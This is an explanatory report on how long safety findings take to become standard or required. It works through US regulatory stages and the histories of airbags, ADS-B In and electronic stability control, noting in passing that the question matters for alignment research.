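# How long safety research takes to reach standard use in cars, aviation and nuclear power

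## What an adoption lag is and who decides when it ends

An adoption lag is the time from when a safety finding is documented to when the resulting safety measure becomes standard or required. The finding might be a hazard that engineers have described or evidence from trials that a device reduces deaths. The measure might be an airbag in every new car, a course that every airline pilot must take, or a backup power supply at every nuclear plant. The lag can last decades even when nobody seriously disputes the finding.

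Anyone who funds or plans safety research needs an estimate of the adoption lag. A programme that starts in 2027, takes three years to produce a result and then waits fifteen years for adoption will change ordinary practice in 2045. If the hazard arrives in 2035, the money might do more good spent on shortening the lag than on the research.

The same question matters for alignment research, which is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. The field is too young to have many completed adoptions, so forecasters have to rely on the record of other fields, and safety engineering looks like a closer match than science in general. A better crop variety spreads because farmers who plant it earn more, but safety research produces avoided harm, which buyers cannot see and sellers struggle to charge for. The benefit also often goes to passengers, pedestrians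 or people who live downwind of a reactor rather than to the firm that pays. AI developers who spend on alignment are plausibly in a similar position, and the later section on alignment discusses how similar.

### The five stages

The lag divides into five stages, and different people control the end of each.

| Stage | Begins with | Ends with | Who mostly controls the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | The first documented hazard or idea | A remedy shown to work | Researchers and those who judge their evidence |
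| Entry | A remedy shown to work | Its first sale or use in service | The manufacturer or operator, plus the regulator where a design needs approval |
| Rule | First use in service | A final rule that requires it | The regulator, or a legislature that forces its hand |
| Compliance | The final rule | The last date by which firms must meet it | The regulator, which writes the date into the rule |
| Turnover | The last compliance date | Presence on 95% of the units in service | Owners, who decide when to scrap or refit old equipment |

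"Units in service" means all the vehicles, aircraft or reactors operating at a given time. Turnover is faster when owners retrofit, meaning they fit the measure to equipment they already have.

The stages can overlap or run out of order. Firms often adopt a measure before any rule exists, so the fleet is already changing while officials draft one. If a hypothetical device went on sale in 2000, became the subject of a final rule in 2008 with a last compliance date of 2012, and reached 95% of cars in 2025, its turnover stage would last 13 years on the definition above, although the fleet would have been changing for 25. A regulator can also require a level of performance that no product on the market yet reaches. The rule then comes before the first sale, and the rule stage has a negative length. Each stage begins where the previous one ends, so the lengths still add up to the whole lag if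 the minus signs are kept. Counting a negative stage as zero overstates the total. Some measures become universal without any rule, and for those the only sensible end event is a level of use.

### Who decides in cars, aviation and nuclear power

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards under a 1966 law and published the first in February 1967. Each standard sets a minimum level of performance (NHTSA, 2020). According to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026), the maker must use reasonable care in certifying that a vehicle complies and must attach a permanent label to it. NHTSA does not approve vehicles before sale but checks compliance afterwards, partly through the random tests described in *OVSC Mission*, a statement from its compliance office.

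A carmaker can generally start selling a working safety device without asking anyone, provided the car still meets the existing standards, so the device can reach the market quickly. The standards apply to new vehicles, though, and older cars stay on the road without the device until their owners scrap them. The 1966 law also requires each standard to be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms. Because the terms must be objective, NHTSA cannot require a device, even one that a study has convincingly shown to save lives, until someone has turned the finding into a test that a car passes or fails at a set speed, distance or force.

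Aircraft makers must first get a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves the design of the aircraft and all its component parts, according to FAA's *How it Works*. The applicant supplies the engineering data and safety assessments and flies the tests; the FAA checks compliance, inspects prototypes and oversees the flight tests. The agency also certifies the factory's ability to build to the approved design and the condition of each aircraft, according to an overview by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering. A major change to an approved design also needs FAA approval, through a supplemental type certificate or an amendment to an existing certificate, according to FAA's *Original Design Approval Process*. A new safety device that substantially alters the aircraft therefore spends part of its entry stage under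 FAA review.

The FAA delegates much of this checking to approved organisations, including units inside the manufacturers, and Congress has repeatedly told it to delegate more. The FAA's *Airworthiness Certification* states that the agency has never let companies certify their own aircraft. But congressional investigators of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes concluded in 2020 that the FAA's oversight of delegated work had been too weak, so the difference from cars is real but smaller than the FAA's wording suggests.

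Aviation differs most from cars in how it treats equipment already in service. When the FAA finds an unsafe condition in a product and expects the same condition in others of that design, it issues an airworthiness directive. Under the federal regulation reproduced in eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, an operator breaks the law on every flight made without the required work. The operator can propose another fix or a different deadline, but needs the FAA's approval to use it. According to FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, the holder of the type certificate is responsible for designing the correction, and the owner or operator is responsible for compliance. A car recall is weaker because the maker must notify owners and offer a remedy, but federal law does not require a private owner to bring the car in.

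The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each US nuclear plant, and the country has fewer than a hundred power reactors, so it can deal with them one by one. NRC staff instructions define a plant's "obligations" as the binding requirements in rules, orders and the plant's own licence, which the plant generally cannot change without the commission's prior approval. This protects safety measures from being removed without review, but it also means that operators may have to wait to install an improvement that affects the licence. A new requirement that the NRC imposes on an already licensed plant is called a backfit and has to pass a separate test, which the section on turnover explains.

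In the European Union, national authorities approve each car model before sale under common rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency certifies aircraft designs and issues its own directives. Each country's nuclear regulator licenses that country's reactors.

### Rules, orders, guidance and promises

A rule binds a whole class, such as every maker of passenger cars. The agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to the important ones before issuing the final text, which is one reason rule stages are long. An order binds the parties it names, and the NRC can use one to impose a requirement on particular licensees without writing a general rule. An airworthiness directive is legally a rule, but it covers only a particular aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance. To require new equipment on a whole category of aircraft, the FAA usually issues a general operating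 rule.

Advisory guidance binds nobody by itself. The NRC's technical reports carry a notice that legally binding requirements appear only in laws, regulations, licences and orders. But guidance still changes what plants do. NRC's *Avoidance of Mischaracterization of Effect of Certain Communications to Licensees* warns staff against wording that makes a request sound like a requirement, but notes that informal communications often lead plants to do what the staff wanted anyway. A plant may also commit to a guide as a condition of its licence, according to NRC's *Guidance Development*, and the guide then binds only that plant. The line between guidance and requirement is even less clear for bulletins and generic letters, which the NRC sends to many plants at once and which "usually require action or response", according to NRC's *Generic Communications Program*.

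A voluntary commitment is a public promise by firms to adopt a measure that no rule requires. Regulators cannot fine a firm merely for breaking it, but customers, insurers and reporters may notice.

The end of a lag is easier to date when adoption comes through a final rule, which has a publication date and a compliance date. When it comes through guidance or a promise, somebody has to count the equipment in use. An analyst who looks only for rules will date such adoptions too late or miss them.

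### The cost-benefit analysis

Before a US agency can issue a major rule, it has to show that the benefits justify the costs. This duty comes mainly from Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. The order also requires agencies to quantify the benefits and costs as far as possible when a rule's annual effect on the economy is $100 million or more. An office within the White House budget office reviews the agency's work and can send it back. The NRC, an independent commission, was exempt from that review until an order of February 2025 extended it to independent agencies, but it had long prepared its own analyses.

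To weigh the costs and benefits of a car standard, analysts first estimate how many vehicles would have the device anyway. They then estimate how many deaths and injuries it would prevent on the remaining vehicles and convert these into money. The Department of Transportation has recently valued each prevented death at about $13 million. Analysts discount benefits that arrive later in a car's life and compare the total with the cost of the parts and their upkeep. As a rough example, a device that adds $50 to each of 15 million new vehicles costs $750 million a year. Ignoring injuries and discounting, it would have to prevent about 58 deaths over the lifetime of each year's new vehicles to cover that cost.

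The analysis can add years to the rule stage, mainly because of the evidence it requires. The most persuasive estimates of how many deaths a device prevents come from comparing real crashes of cars that have the device with those of similar cars that lack it. That comparison is possible only after enough people have bought the device and enough of them have crashed, so the rule may have to wait for voluntary adoption, which makes the rule seem less urgent. Reactor accidents are too rare for this method, so analysts use models of how equipment might fail, and the results are more open to dispute.

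### What the NTSB can and cannot do

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes. It can address recommendations to regulators, manufacturers, operators, unions or trade groups, but it cannot require them to act. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation must answer a recommendation within 90 days and say whether the department will adopt all of it, part of it or none of it, with a timetable for what it accepts and reasons for what it rejects. DOT's *U.S. Department of Transportation Procedures for Handling National Transportation Safety Board Recommendations* (2026), an order issued in July, sets a 30-day limit for urgent recommendations. It also requires agencies such as the FAA and NHTSA to report to the department's leadership any recommendation that has reached an impasse over implementation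 or regulatory costs. The department still does not have to adopt a recommendation. The FAA explains in its public database of this correspondence that a recipient need only state what it is or is not doing, and why.

The board also exerts influence by following each recommendation until closing it, which usually takes several years, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. In 2025 it issued 131 recommendations, closed 67 as acceptable and closed 9 as unacceptable. The closure figures are less encouraging than they look because they leave out every recommendation still open, including those on which an agency and the board are stuck.

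One recommendation that has not been adopted concerns ADS-B In, cockpit equipment that receives the positions nearby aircraft broadcast and warns the crew of traffic. The FAA already requires aircraft in much of the country's controlled airspace to broadcast their position, but not to carry the receiver. The NTSB has recommended requiring ADS-B In since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz with families* (2026), but the FAA has not done so. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. NTSB simulations indicated that the equipment could have alerted the airline crew 59 seconds before impact and the helicopter crew 48 seconds before.

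The investigation ended a year later with 50 recommendations. In July 2026 the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, was still pressing Congress to act, and wrote in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that many of the safety gaps were no closer to being addressed. AVweb reported in *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'* that by September the board had rated the FAA's answers to 11 of 33 recommendations unacceptable. Such a rating embarrasses an agency but has no legal force. By then, the FAA had not said whether it would pursue a rule on ADS-B In.

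Congress can compel adoption. House and Senate leaders reached an agreement in principle on an ADS-B In requirement in November 2026, but they were still negotiating the provisions on military aircraft in December, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*. The version the Senate had passed gives aircraft until 31 December 2031 to comply, according to UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026). Because it covers aircraft already flying, the compliance deadline would also nearly complete turnover, which a standard for new cars cannot do. If that date becomes law, the lag will be about 23 years from the board's 2008 recommendation and just under seven from the collision. Neither figure includes the work before 2008 that produced the equipment.

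## How to date a lag, worked through on the airbag

The two lags for ADS-B In differ only in their start dates. The airbag has a longer history and more dates to choose from. Its inventor applied for a patent in 1952, and US law required airbags in the last group of new passenger vehicles from September 1998. Depending on the dates chosen, an analyst can defend a lag of five years or one of 46 years.

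### Candidate start and end events

The earliest sensible date to start counting from is the date of the patent, or of another document if that described the idea first. This suits someone deciding whether to fund untried work, because it includes the years in which an idea attracts no interest. But it biases the average, because people look up the patents of devices that succeeded and leave out the ideas that failed.

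A working prototype is a later starting point. It can mark when researchers showed that a remedy works, but how strong the evidence is depends on whom and what they tested. A field trial, in which ordinary people drive cars that have the device, comes later still. A lag counted from the trial leaves out most of the engineering and measures how long a proven device takes to be adopted.

The first sale is the end event that is easiest to date. It shows that a firm can build and sell the device, but few people may buy it. A final rule also has an exact date, although the agency can withdraw it before anyone has to comply, or write it so that a different device also satisfies it. The date from which every new car must have the device comes closest to what most people mean by standard use. Older cars without it stay on the road for decades after that, and the section on turnover covers this delay.

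### From the patent to the first cars

In the spring of 1952 John Hetrick, an engineering technician in Pennsylvania, swerved into a ditch, and he and his wife put out their hands to keep their daughter off the dashboard. He applied for a patent that August and received it a year later. The patent, *Safety Cushion Assembly for Automotive Vehicles* (1953), describes several cushions, including one on the instrument panel. When the car slowed sharply, a sprung weight would slide forward and open a valve, and compressed air would fill the cushions. The design probably would not have worked, according to *The Rough Road To Air Bags*, a 1990s history in the magazine Invention & Technology. Hetrick's wife wrote to the Detroit carmakers, but nothing came of it.

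Ford and General Motors (GM) experimented with inflatable restraints in the late 1950s and found it very hard to inflate them in time. Passengers start to leave their seats about 40 milliseconds after a collision begins and strike the interior about 50 milliseconds later, so the system has to detect the crash and fill the bag within roughly the first 40. Ford's researchers timed how fast life rafts inflated, with disappointing results. Ford had promoted seat belts and padded dashboards on its 1956 models, and when sales fell, executives blamed the safety campaign and gave airbags a low priority. Neglect as well as technical difficulty therefore lengthened the research stage.

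Work resumed in 1964, when Eaton, a parts supplier, hired David Peter Hass, who had written a master's thesis on airbags at Chrysler's engineering institute in 1955. Eaton and Ford used a fast valve that the US Army had developed and ran 42 crash tests. In 30 mph barrier collisions, the bags cut the deceleration of the head and chest by 40 to 50 percent. In 1968 the two firms concluded that airbags were feasible, and Ford planned to offer them on its large 1971 models. By the end of 1969 Ford's chief body engineer was reporting "serious performance deficiencies". Child-size dummies close to the bag had received the equivalent of fatal injuries.

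Other parts of the system improved at about the same time. In 1969 Allen Breed, a mechanical engineer, developed a five-dollar crash sensor in which a steel ball breaks free of a magnet and closes an electrical contact. Researchers at Thiokol, a chemical company, began generating the gas with solid propellant, which eliminated the heavy pressure vessel. In 1970, Patrick's *The biomechanical development of injury-attenuating motor vehicle design* still classed the air cushion as experimental, though probably the most promising restraint under development.

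GM fitted airbags to 1,000 Chevrolet Impalas from the 1973 model year for a field trial, then offered them to the public on large Oldsmobiles, Buicks and Cadillacs for model years 1974 to 1976. It had tooled up to build 100,000 of these cars a year but made only 10,321 in three years. It then stopped, and for about eight years nobody in the United States could buy a new car with an airbag.

### Rules that did not last

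In 1967 the Department of Transportation issued the first version of Standard 208, the federal rule on protecting occupants in a crash, which required carmakers to install seat belts. Few people wore them, so the department turned to "passive restraints", which protect people without their having to do anything. These were the airbag and the automatic belt, which is fixed to the door and wraps around the occupant when the door closes. In July 1969 the department proposed requiring passive restraints, initially aiming for January 1972, a date that every manufacturer called impossible.

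In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), Justice Byron White counted approximately 60 rulemaking notices on passive protection. The Department of Transportation added passive protection to the standard in 1970, and in 1972 it required such protection for front seats in cars built after 15 August 1975. An appeals court upheld the basic requirement that year but told the department to specify its test dummy more precisely, because the law called for an objective test.

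In the meantime carmakers could fit an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the belts were fastened. Most did, and drivers hated it. Congress banned mandatory interlocks in 1974 and gave itself a veto over any standard that allowed something other than belts. The department then postponed passive restraints by a year.

In December 1976 Transportation Secretary William Coleman suspended the requirement. He judged passive restraints technologically and economically feasible, but he expected the public to resist them and proposed a trial of up to 500,000 cars instead. His successor, Brock Adams, dropped the trial within months and issued a new rule covering large cars from model year 1982 and all cars by 1984. The new rule still did not require airbags; the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Background Manual On The Occupant Restraint Issue* (1978) stressed that makers could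 meet it with any system that reduced the forces on occupants enough.

The next administration reopened the rule in February 1981, citing the car industry's economic difficulties, and rescinded it that October. NHTSA based the decision on how makers planned to comply, not on any change in how well airbags worked. In 1977 it had assumed that makers would put airbags in 60 percent of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981 they planned automatic belts for about 99 percent, and owners could detach most of these and leave them off. NHTSA concluded that it could no longer count on the rule to get more people restrained, and that about $1 billion was an unreasonable cost for such an uncertain gain.

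The car insurer State Farm and a trade association of insurers sued. In June 1983 all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily by never considering a requirement for airbags alone. If detachable belts were the weak option, the agency could have disallowed them and kept the rest of the rule. Five justices also found that NHTSA had dismissed the belts too quickly, because a driver who reattaches an automatic belt once is protected on every later trip until someone detaches it again. The other four thought the agency had adequately explained its decision on the belts.

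The Court rejected the carmakers' argument that courts should review the withdrawal of a rule as leniently as a decision never to issue one. It held that an agency must give reasons for rescinding a rule, which made a final rule a somewhat firmer end event after 1983. But the Court sent the airbag question back to NHTSA rather than ordering airbags into cars.

### The rules that held

The department issued its next rule on 17 July 1984. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard; Occupant Crash Protection* (1984) required automatic protection in 10 percent of cars from September 1986, 25 percent from September 1987, 40 percent from September 1988 and all cars from September 1989. During the phase-in, a car that protected the driver with something other than automatic belts counted as one and a half cars. The requirement would lapse if states covering two-thirds of the population passed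 adequate seat-belt laws by April 1989. Too few states did, and the requirement took effect. Litigation continued, and a U.S. Department of Justice brief records an appeals judgment on the new rule in September 1986, the month the phase-in began.

By then Mercedes-Benz had brought the airbag back. The 1984 rule dates the company's first American sales of airbag cars to model year 1984, while NHTSA's 2010 review, *Special Crash Investigations*, gives 1985. The rule is more likely to be right because it was written at the time. Chrysler made driver airbags standard in all its model year 1990 cars, and other makers hurried to replace their unpopular automatic belts. In 1991 Congress required airbags for the driver and front passenger in every car built after 1 September 1997 and every light truck built after 1 September 1998.

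Even "the final rule" is therefore ambiguous, since it could mean the 1970, 1977 or 1984 version, which came 18, 25 and 32 years after 1952. The 1991 law, 39 years after 1952, was the first to require airbags specifically.

### Six lags from one history

| Start | End | Lag | Question it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent application, August 1952 | Airbags in all new cars and light trucks, September 1998 | 46 years | How long might an untried idea take to become universal in new vehicles? |
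| Ford and Eaton find airbags feasible, 1968 | First sale, model year 1974 | About 5 years | How quickly can a willing manufacturer turn a prototype into a product? |
| First sale, model year 1974 | All new cars, model year 1998 | 24 years | How long can a device already on the market wait for general adoption? |
| First proposed rule, July 1969 | All new cars and light trucks, September 1998 | 29 years | How long can a contested regulation take from start to finish? |
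| NHTSA judges airbags effective, 1977 | All new cars, September 1997 | 20 years | How long can a regulator's own finding take to reach every buyer? |
| Final rule, July 1984 | Automatic protection in all new cars, September 1989 | 5 years | How much time do makers need once a rule holds? |

The longest lag is about nine times the shortest. For planning research, the most useful lag is probably the 30 years from 1968, when a team had shown a remedy that worked in the laboratory, to September 1998. Forecasters should use the 46-year figure only for ideas as undeveloped as Hetrick's.

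The five stages defined earlier also fit the airbag, though the boundary between the rule and compliance stages is unclear. The research stage took 16 years, entry 5, the rule stage 18 (to the 1991 law) and compliance 7. If the 1984 rule ends the rule stage instead, that stage shrinks to 11 years and compliance grows to 14. The total is 46 years either way, but the choice matters when comparing rule stages across industries.

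### Engineering delay and delay from dispute

One way to separate engineering delay from dispute is to look at the reason officials gave each time they held the airbag back. Until about 1973 the delay came mostly from engineering problems, along with years of neglect after 1956. Engineering was mostly not the constraint from 1973 to 1984, because Coleman accepted that the technology was feasible when he suspended the rule, and NHTSA repeated in its 1981 analysis that basic airbag technology was sound. About 11 of the 46 years can therefore be assigned to dispute. The last 14 went to lead time and a period when makers could legally choose automatic belts instead.

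Comparing planned dates with actual ones gives a range around that figure. The 1977 rule would have put passive restraints in every car by model year 1984, and the 1984 rule did so by model year 1990, so the rescission and its aftermath delayed them by about six years. Measured from the 1972 requirement, which would have applied from model year 1976, the delay is 14 years.

The larger number overstates the delay caused by the dispute, because some engineering remained to be done. GM had sold its airbags only in large cars, and NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984) still listed small cars among its airbag issues, along with sodium azide (the propellant), product liability and the sensor system Breed designed. But the dispute also slowed the engineering. Eaton abandoned airbags in 1978, citing a limited market and the threat of lawsuits, and engineers had hardly any new airbag cars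 on the road to learn from.

### The industry's case

The carmakers told NHTSA that a lap and shoulder belt protected people better than an airbag did, that the two together worked best, and that every car already had the belt. They argued that airbags would add hundreds of dollars to the price of a car to help people who would not fasten their belts. Buyers had ignored Ford's safety package in 1956 and GM's airbags in the 1970s, and the public had objected when the interlock was forced on it. Engineers also worried about what a bag powerful enough to stop an unbelted adult would do to a small child sitting against it.

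The industry was largely right about belts. GM's 1989 study estimated that belts alone reduced driver deaths by about 42 percent, airbags alone by 18 percent and the two together by 47 percent. NHTSA itself concluded in 1984 that well-enforced belt laws would bring the greatest benefit soonest, at almost no cost.

The regulators had also expected too much. In 1977 NHTSA estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. The rule that reformed airbags, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000), gives a little over 3,200 once every car and light truck had airbags. Belt use had risen from about 14 percent in 1983 to 67 percent, which left fewer people for airbags to save, but that explains only part of the gap. NHTSA calculated that raising belt use to 85 percent would cut the number of lives saved to 2,400. Extending that trend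 back to 14 percent gives roughly 5,500, less than half the 1977 figure.

The cost objection depends on how many airbags the makers would have built. GM charged up to $300 for a system covering the whole front seat. At that price on 15 million vehicles a year, with 3,200 deaths prevented, each prevented death costs about $8 million in today's money, below the roughly $13 million at which the Department of Transportation now values preventing a death. Ford charged $815 for a driver's airbag on some 1986 models. At that price, using NHTSA's estimate of 2,300 drivers saved a year, each prevented death costs about $16 million. Option prices at low volume exaggerate what a device costs once every car has it, but a regulator in 1984 could not have known by how much.

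Public acceptance is harder to judge. Over three years, GM sold about a tenth of the airbag cars it had planned to build in one year. This seems to show that buyers didn't want airbags, but *The Wall Street Journal* accused GM and its dealers of discouraging sales. The public changed its mind around 1990, after the 1984 rule had made the alternative an awkward automatic belt rather than no automatic protection. Lee Iacocca, who had gone with Henry Ford II in 1970 to ask President Nixon for relief from the passive-restraint rules, was advertising airbags on television twenty years later as Chrysler's chairman. The industry's prediction that the public would not accept airbags was right when they were an optional extra, but wrong once some form of automatic protection was compulsory.

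### The harm the first airbags did

The concern about children proved correct. NHTSA confirmed the first death caused by an airbag in 1991 and the first death of a child in 1993. A bag pushes hardest at the start of inflation, so it is most dangerous to people close to it. Infants in rear-facing seats had their heads almost against the cover, and unbelted children slid towards it when the driver braked. Most of the crashes were slow ones that the victims would probably have survived without an airbag. By July 2007, airbags had killed 284 people, 180 of them children, according to NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2007).

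NHTSA published counts of both lives saved and lives lost:

| Count to | Estimated lives saved | Confirmed deaths caused | Deaths caused per 100 saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1996 | 1,664 | 52 | 3.1 |
| Spring 2000 | 5,303 | 158 | 3.0 |
| April 2005 | 17,130 | 256 | 1.5 |
| 2008 | 27,022 | More than 290 | 1.1 |

The first column comes from a statistical comparison of death rates with and without airbags, and the second from investigations of individual crashes, which may have missed cases. Even if the investigations missed many deaths, airbags would still have saved far more people than they killed.

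The totals don't show who gained and who lost, though. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection*, a proposal from late 1996, counted drivers and passengers separately. Driver airbags had saved 1,500 people and killed 19, but passenger airbags had saved 164 and killed 33, all but one of them children. With the same airbags in every car on the road and no change in people's habits, passenger airbags would have saved about 714 teenagers and adults a year and killed 128 children.

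The federal test made the problem harder to fix because it required the bag to protect an unbelted dummy in crashes at up to 30 mph, which limited how far makers could reduce the bag's force. In March 1997 NHTSA let makers certify their cars with a sled test instead, which allowed a gentler bag. The sled throws the car backwards on rails without a crash. NHTSA had warned that the change might kill more unbelted adults than it saved children, and presented it as an interim measure. Between model years 1997 and 1998, makers reduced the force of the driver's airbag in 50 to 60 percent of the vehicles NHTSA surveyed. Over their first 27 months on the road, 1998 vehicles had 66 percent fewer airbag deaths per registered vehicle than those of the two previous model years. Some of that improvement came from parents moving more small children to the back seat.

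The May 2000 rule added tests with dummies representing an infant, two young children and a small woman. It also required airbags either to stay switched off for a child or to inflate gently enough not to injure one. Makers phased in these "advanced" airbags from model year 2003, and every new light vehicle had to have them from September 2007. By the end of 2008, NHTSA had confirmed no child deaths from airbags in vehicles certified to the new tests.

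The industry's warning about risk was therefore accurate, but it did not clearly justify waiting. Makers softened many of their airbags within about a year of the test change. Engineers would have learned little about how children sit in cars by waiting longer without airbags on the road. Coleman's trial might not have exposed the problem either. At the death rate NHTSA measured in 1996 and 1997 vehicles, 500,000 cars would have produced only about one airbag death in two years. Children rode in front more often in the 1970s, so the number might have been higher, but investigators would still have had very few cases to learn from.

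The correction also has a lag. Ford's tests with dummies showed the danger to children in 1969, 28 years before the sled test allowed gentler airbags. The final fix reached all new vehicles 16 years after the first confirmed death. If the end event is an airbag that is safe for a child in the front seat, rather than any airbag, the lag from Hetrick's application is 55 years instead of 46.

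## Electronic stability control, stage by stage

Electronic stability control (ESC) keeps a skidding car pointed where the driver is steering by braking one wheel at a time. It took 28 years to go from a first idea to every new car in the United States, compared with 46 for the airbag. The last stage was the fastest. Carmakers had to fit ESC to all new cars seven years after NHTSA published its first evidence from real crashes.

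### How the system works

A car can go out of control in a bend through oversteer or understeer. In oversteer, the rear tyres lose grip first, and the car turns more sharply than the driver intended and may spin. In understeer, the front tyres lose grip first and the car continues straight on. In ordinary driving a car responds in proportion to how far the driver turns the wheel, and few people have practised steering one that no longer does.

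ESC detects the problem from the way the car rotates. Sensors measure the steering angle, speed, sideways acceleration and yaw rate, which is how fast the car turns about a vertical axis. A car that takes ten seconds to drive halfway round a circle has a yaw rate of 18 degrees a second. On a steady curve of radius R at speed v, the sideways acceleration is v²/R and the yaw rate should be v/R, so a computer can divide the acceleration by the speed to find the correct yaw rate. The computer also works out the driver's intended path from the steering angle. If the car rotates faster than it should, it is starting to spin, and if it rotates too slowly, it is running wide of the curve.

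The system then brakes a single wheel, which turns the car. In a left-hand bend it brakes the right front wheel to stop a spin and the left rear wheel to stop the car from running wide. Most versions also cut engine power. ESC cannot create grip, so a car that enters a bend much too fast will still slide off the road, and the system does not help a driver who has fallen asleep.

Cars with anti-lock brakes already had most of the hardware for electronic stability control (ESC). Anti-lock brakes, which the German parts supplier Bosch launched in 1978, have a speed sensor and independent braking at each wheel, according to Insurance-Canada.ca's *Electronic Stability Control Effectively Reduces Single-Vehicle Crash Risk* (2004). A contractor for NHTSA took production systems apart and priced the pieces. Anti-lock brakes cost $368 per vehicle, and ESC added $111, including about $60 for the rotation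 and acceleration sensors, $28 for the steering sensor and $18 for a larger control unit. Carmakers expected only 7 percent of new vehicles to lack anti-lock brakes by model year 2011, so few buyers would have to pay the full $479.

### Dating the stages

Bosch traces the idea to 1983, when its researchers looked for ways to keep a car stable under hard braking in a bend. It set up a development team the next year. In 1992 Bosch and Daimler-Benz formed a joint unit and gave it 36 months to develop a system ready for production. Mercedes-Benz began selling ESC in its S-Class in September 1995, as standard with the 12-cylinder engine and optional with the others. Toyota launched its own version that autumn.

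By 1992 engineers were publishing tests that showed better control, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2004), a US vehicle-safety consultancy. 1992 is therefore a fair end date for the research stage, using the same standard of laboratory evidence that gives 1968 for the airbag.

| Stage | Begins | Ends | ESC | Airbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Bosch's first ideas, 1983 | Published tests, 1992 | 9 years | 16 years |
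| Entry | Published tests, 1992 | First sale, September 1995 | 3 years | 5 years |
| Rule | First sale, 1995 | NHTSA's final rule, April 2007 | 12 years | 18 years |
| Compliance | Final rule, 2007 | All new light vehicles, September 2011 | 4 years | 7 years |
| Total | | | 28 years | 46 years |

If the research stage instead ended with proof from real crashes, it would end in 2003 and last 20 years. The entry stage would then be minus eight years, because Mercedes was selling the system long before anyone could count the crashes it prevented. Counting from the introduction of anti-lock brakes in 1978 would add five years to the total.

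The European Union required ESC slightly later than the United States, on new car models from November 2011 and on all new cars from November 2014.

### The test that killed nobody

In autumn 1997 a journalist testing the new Mercedes A-Class for a Swedish car magazine swerved as if to avoid an elk. The fully loaded car, travelling at 37 mph, rolled over, but nobody died. Mercedes stopped production, recalled the cars already sold and fitted ESC, along with new tyres and suspension parts. Safety Research & Strategies put the cost at 50 million marks (about $23 million) for the recall and another 100 million marks to change new cars.

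The Mercedes A-Class's failed moose test mattered because the A-Class was a small car that cost less than a Volkswagen Golf, and ESC had until then been a luxury feature. In 1998 trade journals reported that Ford and Volkswagen wanted it on their cheaper models. The test was only part of the reason, since Bosch began making a smaller, cheaper yaw-rate sensor the same year, which would have brought the price down anyway.

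The effect was weaker in the United States, where Mercedes did not sell the A-Class. By model year 2004, ESC was standard on 23 percent of new model lines and optional on 14 percent, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024). Those figures count each model line once, regardless of sales. NHTSA estimated that 16 percent of vehicles from that model year had ESC, up from 10 percent the year before. Its first figure for 2003 was 7.4 percent, according to Insurance Journal's *Study Lauds Driver Stability Systems for Reducing Single Car Crashes by 35%* (2004). The American share reached 19 percent in model year 2005. By then, more than 60 percent of newly registered cars in Germany had ESC, though neither country required it.

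### The crash studies

Officials had a reason to wait for data from real crashes. Anti-lock brakes, which NHTSA had strongly recommended, did well on test tracks, but once carmakers fitted them widely, researchers found no overall fall in crashes and more single-vehicle crashes in some conditions. Safety Research & Strategies argued that the experience left the agency wary of electronic aids. This may have made regulators slower to trust ESC, even though anti-lock hardware made it cheap.

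Researchers rarely know how far each car travels, so they usually cannot compare crashes per mile. As a measure of how much a group of cars is driven, most studies of ESC use crashes that it cannot affect, such as being hit from behind. Suppose the old version of a model had 200 skidding crashes and 400 of these control crashes, and the version with ESC had 60 and 200. The ratio of skidding crashes to control crashes fell from 0.5 to 0.3, so the estimated reduction in skidding crashes is 40 percent.

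The early Swedish evidence was limited. A study of crashes from 2000 to 2002 compared similar or identical models with and without the system and found 22 percent fewer crashes with it, with a margin of error of 21 points either way. A larger Swedish study, published in 2005, found 16.7 percent fewer injury crashes, excluding rear-end collisions, and 21.6 percent fewer serious and fatal crashes.

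NHTSA published its first results on ESC in September 2004. It compared models before and after ESC became standard on them, using fatal crashes across the country from 1997 to 2003 and police reports from five states. ESC cut fatal single-vehicle crashes by 30 percent for cars and 63 percent for sport utility vehicles (SUVs). A month later, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported that ESC cut fatal single-vehicle crashes by 56 percent and all single-vehicle crashes by 41 percent. According to Time, the institute estimated that ESC on every vehicle could have saved about 7,000 lives in 2003.

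NHTSA repeated its study in 2006 with seven states and a stricter set of control crashes. It found that ESC reduced fatal single-vehicle crashes by 35 percent for cars and 67 percent for light trucks, which include SUVs, vans and pickups. Fatal single-vehicle rollovers fell by 69 and 88 percent, respectively. The agency also cited a University of Iowa simulator experiment in which 120 drivers each faced three emergencies. Drivers lost control in 50 of 180 trials without ESC and 6 of 180 with it. WardsAuto's *New Study Confirms ESC Effectiveness* reports that Bosch and its rival Continental Teves paid for simulator research at Iowa through a coalition they had formed to promote the technology. The crash data did not depend on either company.

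The main weakness of the early analysis was its sample, which included few SUVs and whose cars were mostly Mercedes, BMW and expensive General Motors models. NHTSA later reran the analysis with many more models. NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017) gives the reduction in fatal single-vehicle crashes as 38 percent for cars and 56 percent for light trucks. The early result for luxury cars therefore held for ordinary cars, while the result for light trucks shrank by about a sixth.

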